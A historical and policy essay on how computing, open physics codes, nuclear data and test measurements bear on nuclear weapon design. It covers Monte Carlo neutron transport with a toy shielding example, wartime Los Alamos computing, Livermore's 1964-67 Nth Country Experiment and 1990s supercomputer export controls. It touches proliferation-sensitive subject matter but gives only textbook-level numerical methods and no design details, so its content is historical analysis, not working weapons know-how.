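# Cheap Computing, Public Physics Codes and the Calculations Behind Nuclear Weapon Design

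## What had to be calculated, and who could do it before 1964

A nuclear weapon releases energy through a chain reaction in which heavy atoms split and throw out neutrons, some of which split more atoms. This principle has been public since 1945, but predicting how a particular design will perform is much harder than understanding the principle, and trial and error is a poor way to do it. Harlow and Metropolis recalled in *Computing & Computers* (1983) that the nature of an atomic bomb ruled out extensive field testing at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first ones. Its physicists had to develop numerical methods that could stand in for experiments.

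The weapons laboratories became good at these calculations. Outsiders could read much of the same physics but could predict far less about a design from it, and this difference is the calculation gap. In 1964 the American laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to see how far outsiders could get.

The gap has five possible parts, and each can close while the others stay open:

1. Machine speed. The outsider's computer may be too slow to finish the calculation.
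2. Software. The outsider may have no program, or no numerical method, that solves the equations.
3. Physical data. The program needs numbers that describe how real materials behave.
4. Measurements to check against. Without them nobody knows how far the answer is from the truth.
5. A person who can judge the answer. Someone has to pose the problem sensibly and notice when the result is absurd.

Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, similarly distinguishes computers from a computing facility, which also needs numerical methods and staff to "setup and interpret the solutions". Good judgement can sometimes make up for slow machines. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, cites historians who thought the wartime theorists' skill at approximation was a key reason they finished so quickly. Fast machines are less able to make up for poor judgement,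 since they will finish a badly posed problem just as quickly as a good one.

### Neutrons and fluids

Neutronics is the calculation of how neutrons move through matter and cause reactions. An engineer designing a concrete reactor shield, for example, wants to know what fraction of the neutrons reaches the people on the far side. Each neutron flies straight until it meets a nucleus, which may absorb it or send it off in a new direction at a new speed. Cross-sections give the probability of each kind of reaction per unit of distance travelled. They vary with the material and the neutron's speed, and experimenters have to measure them. Any single step is easy to compute, but the steps combine in an enormous number of sequences, and no simple formula covers a real shield with ducts and joints.

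Hydrodynamics is the calculation of how materials move and change under pressure. To calculate the airflow round a wing, an engineer divides the surrounding space into small cells, gives each one a pressure, a density and a velocity, and computes how neighbouring cells push on each other over a short interval. The engineer repeats this step thousands of times. The calculation also needs an equation of state, the relation between a material's pressure, density and temperature. The subject is hard because its equations are nonlinear, so doubling a cause need not double the effect. For example, lift rises roughly in proportion to a wing's tilt while the tilt is small, but if the wing tilts too far, the air separates from its upper surface and the wing stalls.

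### Monte Carlo transport

Monte Carlo transport means following many simulated particles through random collisions and averaging the results. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from brain surgery. Summerscales (2023) recounts in *Hitting the Jackpot* that Ulam wondered how likely he was to win a hand. The odds were too hard to work out by combinatorics, but he could estimate them by laying out the cards a hundred times and counting the wins. He thought almost immediately of applying the same method to neutrons.

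Suppose a shield is a 30 cm thick slab of an imaginary material in which a neutron travels 10 cm on average between collisions. A neutron enters head-on. The computer draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a distance in centimetres, $d = -10 \ln r$. This formula gives many short flights and a few long ones, in the right proportions. If $r$ is 0.50, the neutron collides after 6.9 cm. If $r$ is 0.04, the distance is 32 cm, so the neutron crosses the slab without hitting anything.

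At each collision the computer draws another random number. If three collisions in ten end in absorption, a number below 0.3 ends the history. Otherwise the neutron scatters, further random numbers pick its new direction (and, in a fuller model, its new speed), and the procedure repeats from the neutron's new position. Eventually the slab absorbs the neutron, or the neutron leaves through one of the two faces. After 10,000 histories, the estimated leakage is the fraction of neutrons that left through the far face.

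How good is that estimate? Suppose the true leakage is 10 per cent.

| Histories | Expected leaks | Typical scatter in the count | Error in the leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300 | 0.03 points |

The scatter in the number of leaks is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the number of histories and $p$ the true leakage. A hundred times as many histories make the scatter only ten times larger, because lucky and unlucky neutrons mostly cancel. Dividing by $N$ gives an error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so one more decimal digit takes a hundred times the work. A good shield requires even more histories because leaks are rare. If one neutron in 10,000 gets through, 10,000 histories produce a single leak on average, and it takes about a million to collect the hundred leaks needed to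 fix the answer to within 10 per cent. This is why statistical sampling, an old idea, had found so little use before electronic computers. The physicist Herbert Anderson, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), said the labour put people off unless the need was compelling.

Running more histories does not correct errors in the data, however. It only gives the wrong answer more precisely. In the imaginary slab, 5.0 per cent of the neutrons cross without a collision. If the cross-sections in the computer are 5 per cent too low, that figure comes out 16 per cent too high. In a slab 100 cm thick, the same error in the data makes the result 65 per cent too high.

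### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking its predictions against measurements of the real thing. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines the terms similarly, but adds that validation always depends on the model's intended use, which determines how accurate the model must be.

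Programmers verify a code by running it on problems whose answers they already know. The fraction of neutrons that cross the slab without a collision has an exact formula, so a Monte Carlo code that misses it by much more than the statistical error has a bug. Where no exact answer exists, programmers can manufacture one. They pick a solution, substitute it into the equations to find the sources it requires, and check whether the code recovers it. Agreement between two codes is weaker evidence, and the National Research Council does not count it as verification, because often nobody can verify the reference code either, and the two may not be modelling quite the same problem.

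A code can pass verification but fail validation because its equations may describe the world poorly. Aircraft wings are a well-documented example. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews a series of exercises, begun in 2010, in which engineers from many countries compute the airflow around the same wing, set for take-off or landing, and usually compare the results with wind-tunnel measurements. Most of them used a standard method that averages out the turbulent eddies and replaces them with a simplified model. In 2017 the organisers included a small verification problem for one popular turbulence model, and only 6 of 19 codes passed it fully. In 2022, on a similar problem, all but two submissions were acceptable. Verification had clearly improved, but the standard method still could not reliably predict the flow near maximum lift, and codes that had passed the test still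 disagreed with one another on the full wing. Rumsey reports a guess that their grids of cells were far too coarse, so some of the trouble may be numerical, but he doubts that the standard method can predict this flow reliably.

A code can even match a measurement and be wrong. When the standard method got total lift about right near the maximum in 2017, it typically did so "for the wrong reasons", with too much separated flow on the outer wing and too little near the root. The engineers found these errors, which total lift alone would not have revealed, because they also had pressure readings along the wing and pictures of the flow over its surface.

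The result also depends on the user. Near stall, the starting guess can change the solution a calculation reaches. *Fourth AIAA High-Lift Prediction Workshop* (2023), a journal summary, also lists this problem. Participants learned to start from a finished solution at a lower angle of attack. The National Research Council names expert judgement among the things that inform such modelling choices.

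Validation also becomes less useful the more a new case differs from those already measured. A code that has matched past measurements well will probably do about as well on a similar case, but new conditions can involve physics that the model handles badly, and the old comparisons are then a poor guide to the size of the error. The National Research Council notes that in a problem with many parameters, virtually every new case lies outside the range that the measurements cover. For a nuclear weapon, the most important measurements come from nuclear test explosions, and those data belong to the states that carried out the tests.

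### Los Alamos without electronic computers

Originally, a "computer" was a person. In the spring of 1943 two young theorists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, set up a hand-computing group at Los Alamos with desk calculators and about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists there. By Lewis's account it grew to 25 people, the largest group in the laboratory's Theoretical Division. Mary Frankel, its first supervisor, wrote forms that were in effect the software, breaking each problem into single operations such as adding two numbers and writing the result in a given place. The group ran its more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked them at points along the way.

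By late 1943 the group could not keep up. Dana Mitchell, who handled procurement, suggested buying IBM's punched-card accounting machines, which he had seen astronomers at Columbia University use for computing. The machines arrived in April 1944. A deck of cards held the state of the calculation at one instant, with one card for each point in space. Operators carried the deck through about a dozen machines, each wired for its own operation, and each trip through the machines advanced the calculation by one time step. Harlow and Metropolis recalled that a card spent between one and five seconds at each machine, and that dust in the relays caused at least one error in every third step.

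Hardly anyone knew how to use such machines for science. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician who had come to Los Alamos for a different job, was the only person there with formal training on them. She designed the wiring and trained the operators, most of them soldiers with technical backgrounds.

The machines were not much faster than people. When the physicist Richard Feynman staged a race, the human computers kept up for about two days before tiring. Much of the later gain came from better organisation. Lewis says the first problem took three months, but Archer says it was finished in May 1944, which would mean it took well under two months. Feynman then got permission to tell the soldiers what they were working on. They began to run two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours, and the time for a problem fell to about three weeks. New IBM multipliers, two of which could also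 divide, helped as well. The group finished eight problems by the end of 1944 and seventeen more in 1945.

The first nuclear weapons preceded electronic computing. Los Alamos exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, was not complete until the end of that year. ENIAC could do in 30 seconds what took a human computer 20 hours, which made it 2,400 times faster. Computers that stored their own programs, as Harlow and Metropolis put it, "simply didn't exist".

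Calculation still mattered. Lewis credits the simulations with helping in the choice of design, and says that hand computing alone was impractical for the hydrodynamics. The work therefore needed a minimum computing speed, but modified office machines were fast enough. Los Alamos was unusually strong in the other four parts. Its theorists wrote their own methods, its experimenters measured the data on the same site, it could fire a test, and it had people such as Hans Bethe, Feynman and John von Neumann to look at the answers.

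### ENIAC and after

The first successful Monte Carlo production run on ENIAC took place on 17 April 1948, according to *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, in which Haigh, Priestley and Rope used the machine's log book and other archives. *Computing on the mesa* dates the first run to 1947, but that was the year of the plan, which John von Neumann set out in a letter in March. His wife, Klara, seems to have done most of the diagramming and coding. By her own account she had only "some college algebra and some trig". She worked beside the machine for a month with the physicist Nicholas Metropolis.

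The run covered seven problems and produced more than 20,000 cards. Each stage started from 100 simulated neutrons, a number the team kept fixed by duplicating or discarding cards by hand. By the square-root rule, a proportion estimated from a sample of 100 can be uncertain by as much as five percentage points, but a larger sample would have taken more time and more cards. Von Neumann called the method "clearly a 100% success" and added, three days later, that the output would take some work to interpret. A second run followed in October and November 1948. Early in 1949 Metropolis traced an error to one of its problems, and Ulam wrote to von Neumann that the laboratory would have to repeat it.

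Secrecy already applied more strictly to some parts of the gap than to others. Ulam promoted the Monte Carlo method on a national lecture tour before anyone had published it. But Haigh and colleagues describe the nuclear data used in the ENIAC runs as the most militarily sensitive part of the operation, and the archives hold Klara von Neumann's triplicate receipts for classified material.

Until 1952 Los Alamos owned nothing more advanced than punched-card machines, and its staff travelled to use other people's computers. Then it finished its own, the MANIAC, which could perform up to 10,000 operations a second. It leased an IBM 701 in 1953, then moved to the more capable 704, and in 1961 received IBM's Stretch, which was about 35 times as powerful as a 704 and by far the most powerful computer in the world. According to Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva*, about 250 staff members ran more than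 700 problems on the 701s and 704s between April 1953 and June 1956, supported by 46 programmers and operators and 15 IBM maintenance staff. In Britain, William Penney's weapons programme gained access to a Ferranti Mark I at the University of Manchester in 1951 and had a Mark I* by 1954.

In the early 1960s, governments and their contractors did most of the computing on this scale, though not only for weapons design. The British and French atomic energy agencies and the US Weather Bureau adopted Stretch. At Los Alamos, Bengt Carlson's group used Stretch to develop radiation transport codes that were later applied to reactor design, shielding and medical physics.

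## The 1964 to 1967 experiment and what its physicists could not calculate

Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons. American intelligence analysts had spent years asking which country would be the fourth. After France tested a weapon in early 1960, they began to write about the "Nth country", meaning any one of an unknown number that might follow. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. It is still unclear why Livermore's managers responded with an experiment, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that published the newest documents on it.

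The experiment was Livermore's own, so the people who set the problem also judged the answer. The laboratory, then named the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. Popular accounts tend to get the sponsor wrong. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits Pentagon officials, although *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) had already corrected a newspaper that called it an Army project.

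### The question and the rules

James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, edited the experiment's summary report and introduced its briefings. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) includes a transcript of one briefing, with large parts blacked out. Frank told his audience that after the Second World War many people seemed to believe the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that the understanding behind them was much harder to pass on. (Scholars now use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of such understanding that people cannot easily write down.) He said everyone knew roughly how the existing nuclear powers had developed their weapons, but nobody had looked very thoroughly at the minimum required.

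Frank and his colleagues narrowed the problem so that a few people could work on it. They ignored treaties and politics. They also excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear materials, which Frank called the first major technical problem. The goal was only a "credible" design for a nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, or energy release.

Neither term came with a number. Dobson and Selden later said that their only guidance on yield was a passage in the original May 1964 proposal suggesting that a few such weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations. The historian Alex Wellerstein takes this to mean about a dozen kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) is the most sceptical published reading of the experiment.

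The first two recruits, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, came to Livermore as postdoctoral researchers on one-year appointments. Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined them in the spring of 1965. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had worked at Berkeley on beta decay and nuclear magnetic moments, Pipkorn at Illinois on solid-state physics, and Selden at Wisconsin on liquid helium.

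Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the experiment widely known. The magazine summarised the article as the story of three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge, which is an exaggeration, since Dobson's doctoral work was in nuclear physics. The gaps in their knowledge were more specific. Frank said that physicists typically arrived at Livermore with no training in hydrodynamics, neutron diffusion theory or the equations of state of real materials, and without much knowledge of reactors.

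The physicists could read any unclassified material they could find. They could ask the laboratory's staff for experiments or computations, and the staff were to use only information and techniques from the open literature in any experiments. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who produces it, so the physicists needed security clearances to work with their own ideas. They worked inside the laboratory's fence but apart from its other staff.

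The physicists and the committee that oversaw them could communicate only in writing. Frank's reason was that a raised eyebrow or surprised expression can give away a secret. An experienced designer who winced at a bad idea could save a beginner months of work. The committee and the support staff also agreed never to volunteer anything or do more than they were asked. Frank compared them to the New Englander who tells a tourist that yes, this road goes to Boston, but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the other way. He admitted that this rule might slow the work down, and that a real Nth country would not behave like that.

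### Three man-years

Dobson and Pipkorn agreed to spend half their time on the experiment. The laboratory expected it to last a year, and reappointed them when they had not finished by then. Selden worked on it full time. By the end of 1965 they had a first complete design. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, and Dobson and Selden submitted the final report that December. Selden later said it was "incredible" how they had kept underestimating how long the work would take.

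The usual figure for the total effort is three man-years. According to Dobson and colleagues, almost half of that went into writing the final report and other documentation, so the design work took perhaps a year and a half of one person's time. These figures leave out the hours that Livermore's staff spent on calculations and experiments for the physicists, and nobody seems to have published a total for those hours.

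The designers chose plutonium implosion, the harder of the two approaches the United States had used in 1945, though they acknowledged that the other one would have given them a final design much sooner. They thought implosion had more potential for development and found it a more challenging problem "and hence appealing". F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who critiqued the design for the laboratory's summary report, remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results. A team that picks the harder problem relies more on its predictions, so this team's difficulties with calculation may be a poor guide to those of a team that picks the easier one.

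They had a large advantage over the wartime physicists because they knew a bomb could work. They also had twenty years of published work on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Selden described going to the library, looking under every relevant subject and stumbling on one thing after another. Dobson said that what they found greatly reduced the need for preliminary experiments. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes both men from Stober's interviews.

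In April 1967 the design underwent what the laboratory called a hypothetical test. The designers had proposed what they would measure if the device were fired, and the laboratory's test group told them to assume it had been and gave them results. Since nothing exploded, those results can only have come from Livermore's own calculations and experience. The exercise therefore compared an outsider's prediction with an insider's. Livermore's prediction drew on test data from real explosions, which makes it a much better standard for comparison than most other codes would provide, but nobody ever measured how this particular device would have behaved.

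### Whose computers and whose codes

Two official statements about the computing seem to conflict. On 5 December 1967 Robert Fulton of the State Department invited colleagues to a briefing on the experiment. He wrote in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (1967) that the physicists had no access to classified information but were allowed to have calculations made on the laboratory's computers. Eby and Germain, however, wrote that the laboratory's detailed calculations used codes "unavailable to the Nth Country physicists".

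The two statements are consistent if computers are distinguished from the programs run on them. Livermore gave the physicists time on its computers and staff to run them, but did not share its weapons codes. Dobson and Selden said they received only the results of the calculations they requested.

Livermore's computers were probably as good as any in the world. *An Interview with Sidney Fernbach*, who spent much of his time finding the laboratory bigger and faster computers, includes a list of them by delivery date. By early 1964 the laboratory had received a Stretch, the IBM machine that Los Alamos also used, along with a UNIVAC LARC and several large models from IBM and Control Data. Its first Control Data 6600 arrived in April 1964, a month before Dobson and Pipkorn received their task. It is unclear which of these ran the experiment's calculations, or for how many hours. But any computer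 on Fernbach's list from the 1960s was many thousands of times faster than the punched-card machines used for the first weapons, so a lack of speed is unlikely to have held the three physicists back.

Software was a more serious shortage. Dobson and Selden could have calculations done by methods from the open literature, but they could not use the programs that Livermore's own designers relied on, which gave different answers. They also never ran a code themselves. Someone who uses a code every day learns its weaknesses, such as which answers change when the grid cells get smaller, or which depend on a single doubtful number in the data. Dobson and Selden had to decide on paper what to ask for, send off the request and interpret the reply. They said that coming up with the right questions seemed to be a major part of the problem, which is understandable, since the support staff would answer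 a badly framed question exactly as written.

The physicists were also short of data, and their critics agreed. Eby and Germain wrote that the physicists "correctly observe" that they had very little firm information about the criticality of their system, meaning whether a chain reaction in it would sustain itself and by what margin. A faster computer would not have answered this neutronics question, just as extra histories could not correct the bad data in the imaginary shield.

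The physicists also had no test data to check their answers against, although the staff could do experiments for them with open techniques. Wellerstein argues that the established nuclear powers are confident because they used the results of their test explosions to calibrate both their equations and their feel for the work. In his view, the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon after the Manhattan Project is having any confidence that it will perform as expected. Critics made the same objection to the amateur paper designs of the 1970s.

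The experiment gave its physicists roughly the best computers available but left most of the rest of the calculation gap open. It is a poor test of what computers contribute, since the team never had to work without them, but it is decent evidence that a fast computer does not make up for missing codes, data and measurements.

### Did the design work?

The designers believed that it would. In their view the final design was "credible without a test", though they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing one. It was a fairly bold claim for people who had changed their predicted yield as late as February 1967, two months before the hypothetical test. (The laboratory's staff teased them that such last-minute changes were traditional.)

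Eby and Germain concluded that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein quotes the surviving sentences of their critique, which stand between long redactions. The laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with "both of these numbers", but the surviving text does not show what the numbers were, or the size or direction of the disagreement. The reviewers could not retrace the predictions from the data in the physicists' report. They complained that the physicists had not estimated one effect on the yield and had not explained a discrepancy. Their conclusion follows a reference to "this extreme sensitivity", whose subject is blacked out.

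Wellerstein concluded from this in 2012 that nobody knows the design was a flop, but there is no evidence that it was a success, and people who cite the experiment to show that nuclear weapons are easy to design may be misleading their readers. He saw nothing in the summary report to imply that anyone except the postdocs expected the design to work as planned. His hunch was that it would have yielded no more than a few kilotons, if anything. He doubted that three postdocs had enough of the necessary skills between them, but thought that three more senior physicists with relevant experience, and some help from engineering and chemistry, might have enough.

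The documents published in 2025 weaken part of this argument, because they show that at least some people at Livermore thought the experiment had succeeded and said so at the time. In the briefing transcript, Frank tells his audience it is unclassified that the experiment used only unclassified sources and that it was successful. The same report lists questions for the laboratory that assume success, such as whether its staff were surprised by the outcome. On 10 April 1967 the overseeing committee gave the physicists a party to celebrate "N = 6", with a cake that welcomed them to the club. (China had become the fifth nuclear power in October 1964.) Fulton, who had already attended a briefing, called the design workable.

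Frank did not define success, or at least no definition survives in the released text. The witnesses are also not independent, since Fulton was a State Department official repeating what the laboratory had told him. The best-known evidence comes from Frank again. Dobson told journalists in 2003 that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank took the two designers aside and said that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson was recalling a private remark some 35 years later, and the remark is vague, as Wellerstein points out. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so "the same order of magnitude" could reasonably cover anything from about 5 to 50 kilotons.

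Dobson and colleagues write that the laboratory presented the test results to the designers in April 1967, more than a year before the last briefings, and that the briefing itself included a section on what the results had taught them. Frank also announced the experiment's success in his introduction, just before Dobson and Selden took over. This conflicts with the popular story about the remark, repeated by Nautilus, in which the designers heard nothing about their result until Frank spoke to them. Perhaps the results left them unsure whether the design was any good, but the redactions hide too much for an outsider to tell. The conflict suggests some caution about the details of a memory that has been used as much of the evidence for the experiment's success.

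The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the outcome undetermined, which is fair on the published evidence. It also writes that Eby and Germain had little confidence in the experiment's success, which goes further than their surviving words. They attacked the physicists' confidence in the yield. A device could explode with considerable force even if its designers had no good grounds for the yield they predicted. Frank edited the volume that contains the critique, so he presumably knew of its objections when he called the experiment a success, and he may have seen no contradiction.

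It seems most likely from the public record, though far from certain, that Livermore thought the design would produce a substantial explosion but that its designers could not say how large. The dispute over whether the experiment succeeded is mostly about the first point. The laboratory's reviewers were clear about the second, which concerns the gap in the designers' calculations.

### What a single trial can support

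When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory was selective in hiring physicists and even more selective with postdocs, who it wanted to have shown they could do independent research. He said the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

His answer counters the idea that the laboratory picked the three people at random or for their ignorance, but it should not reassure anyone much. One in four is not a small share of physicists, and a government that wanted a weapon would choose from its best people, let them work on it more than half-time, and probably let them talk to one another's colleagues.

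Livermore ran the experiment once, with one team. If it was a success, it shows that success is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often similar teams would succeed under the same rules. A team with only a 5 per cent chance would still succeed one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard a single success rules out only chances below 5 per cent.

The conditions also differed from those of a real country. The recruits had excellent technical staff on call, whom a new weapons programme would have to find and train. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and the summary report has an appendix on possible security leaks that they noticed there and in the open literature (reviewers removed the details). These conditions would make the result look better than it should. The part-time work, slow written exchanges and unhelpful assistants would make it look worse,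 and the net effect cannot be determined.

The experiment also could not show whether materials or know-how is the greater obstacle, because Frank's group assumed from the start that the materials were available. Nautilus concludes from it that the limit is access to plutonium and uranium rather than scientific know-how. That may well be true, and Burr also considers the materials the most significant barrier to proliferation, but the better evidence is in an appendix on costs. It put a typical price for the plants at $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred, far more than three man-years of physicists' time.

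A comparison team would have helped most with the question of calculation. If Livermore had given a second group the same library and computers, plus the laboratory's own codes, comparing the two groups' predictions would have shown how much the codes helped. The only comparison is the one Eby and Germain made, and its numbers are still secret.

The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld its main conclusions and the whole bibliography. It redacted the 1969 report even more heavily. The secrecy is understandable, and neither Burr nor the National Security Archive objects to protecting design information. But the Archive has appealed, arguing that the reviewers may have withheld information they had already released elsewhere.

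One of the missing passages would be especially relevant to what the two designers could not calculate. The experiment formally ended in September 1968 with visits to Livermore's explosives site and the Nevada Test Site, and an open discussion between the laboratory's staff and the two designers. Dobson left to teach physics. Selden joined the laboratory's fission design group, where he could learn how the insiders worked. In March 1969, after almost half a year there, he wrote an epilogue reassessing the experiment. The reviewers released its opening, which describes the visits, and blacked out the rest.

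## 1970s to 2000s: personal computers and the attempt to control computing power

For most of the Cold War there were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American companies made almost all of them. Foreign buyers needed an export licence, so the US government could try to maintain one part of the calculation gap, the difference in machine speed, by refusing licences. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) explains that the early machines were large, that very few were made, and that buyers depended on the manufacturer for support long after delivery. It was therefore hard to obtain or run one in secret, which made machine speed a convenient part of the gap to control.

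The calculations behind nuclear weapon design became much easier to do once ordinary computers were powerful enough. By 1998, the government's analysts thought that a new nuclear state could do them on personal computers.

### Who could buy a fast computer

The controls began as part of the embargo on the Soviet bloc. From 1949 the United States and its allies agreed on lists of restricted goods through CoCom, a committee in Paris where any member could block another's sale.

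The United States also worried about what its allies would do with fast computers. In April 1964, the same spring that Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, it adopted a policy against selling equipment that would directly help an ally build a strategic nuclear force outside NATO. A decade later, the military division of the French Atomic Energy Commission wanted a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, for nuclear weapons research. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the French attached great practical and symbolic importance to it. According to a document published by the State Department, American officials had led the French to expect approval, and the French had ordered the machine. IBM then protested, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. A French official was still asking about the request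 in November 1975, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze*.

France had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960, so it already had its own computer programs, experts and measurements. A faster computer would have added to an established programme rather than helped a beginner, a distinction American policy did not always make.

Japan learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate their sales. As the Cold War ended, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons became the main argument for export controls on these machines. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could build an arsenal without exploding a weapon, and people who shared his view feared that simulation would replace tests.

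Cray, the leading American supercomputer company, applied in 1990 to sell a machine to India. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, by which time India had built its own supercomputer and was offering it for sale. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had slowed India's weapons work, and that India would probably not have built its own machine if it could have bought one elsewhere. The refusal may have both delayed India's work and given it a reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

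### How MTOPS worked

A licensing system needs a rule for which computers count as fast. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and a physics code consists mostly of such operations.) In 1991 the Commerce Department, which issued the licences, began measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

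Roughly, an engineer multiplied the number of arithmetic operations a processor could complete per clock tick by the number of ticks per second, then reduced the result if the processor worked with short, less precise numbers. A chip that ticked 500 million times a second and completed two full-length operations per tick would rate 1,000 MTOPS. A computer with several processors rated somewhat less than the sum of their ratings. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that one of Intel's Itanium chips rated 6,500 MTOPS and a server with 32 of them rated 190,000, about nine-tenths of their combined rating.

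These ratings assumed that every processor always had numbers ready to work on. Real processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other processors, and MTOPS took little account of this. In December 1997 a meeting of officials, academics and people from the industry found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The meeting still thought the measure good enough for a single processor. By 2000 the experts had changed their minds, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

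### How the limits rose

In 1993 the government still defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration, which had strong support in the computer industry, raised the threshold to 2,000 that year, but the general licensing limit settled at 1,500 in 1994. Johnston attributes the lower limit to lobbying by the US arms control agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson say that Japan objected to the higher figure.

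A larger change, which took effect in January 1996, raised the general limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licences. Countries in the fourth, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The third tier held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers and those suspected of weapons work needed one from 2,000 MTOPS upwards.

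These were the main changes for the third tier over the next six years:

| Date of change | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Under the usual version of Moore's law, chips double in speed every 18 months, which makes them 16 times faster in six years. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in that time and the military limit 95-fold. Officials were therefore loosening the policy as well as keeping pace with faster chips, although organisations on a published list of suspect buyers still needed licences.

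The 1996 rules left it to the exporter to decide whether a customer was civilian. The number of computer licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained American computers ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. Its chief executive said the Russians had told the company the computers were for environmental science. Press reports rated the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, a speed that exporters could sell without a licence to a civilian buyer but not to a weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over exports to Russia and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

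Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that made exporters notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials had ten days to object. The law also required the government to visit every such computer after delivery. Inspectors could usually confirm that a computer was in the right place, but not what it was calculating. By January 2002 about 700 visits were overdue, some of them to computers that were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls. (McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 1997 law as partly a response to a House select committee's report on China, but the House did not create that committee until 1998.)

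### What the Energy Department found

The government had raised the limits in 1996 without studying what particular countries could do with the machines. Scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories had gathered information on how high-speed computers could help with nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision. A House committee ordered a study in December 1997, and the Energy Department finished it in June 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on security risks, summarised the results.

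Department of Energy analysts concluded that the benefit of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data to check its codes against. An emerging nuclear state could probably produce only weapons of fairly simple design, "for which personal computers are adequate".

The analysts expected established programmes to gain more, and China to gain most, especially if a ban on testing came into force. Russia had tested so often that faster machines would add less, although they could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because their underground tests in May 1998 had given them measurements to use in their calculations.

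GAO's brief summary does not include the calculations or evidence behind its sentence on personal computers, or a definition of "adequate". The finding fits the history, since any personal computer of 1998 was far faster than the punched-card machines Los Alamos used for the first weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson go further and write that scientists designed those weapons with slide rules, but they omit the punched-card machines.

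### "Choke point" or "enabling technology"

The Commerce Department defended the 1996 change by arguing that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It made its fullest case at a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). William Reinsch, who ran Commerce's export controls, told the senators that many office workstations had more computing power than the United States had used to develop all the bombs in its arsenal. He thought skill in software design, manufacturing techniques, experience of building weapons and good test data all mattered much more than a fast machine. He conceded that people could do nuclear weapons design on an office PC and that selling PCs therefore harmed national security, but he saw little that anyone could do about it.

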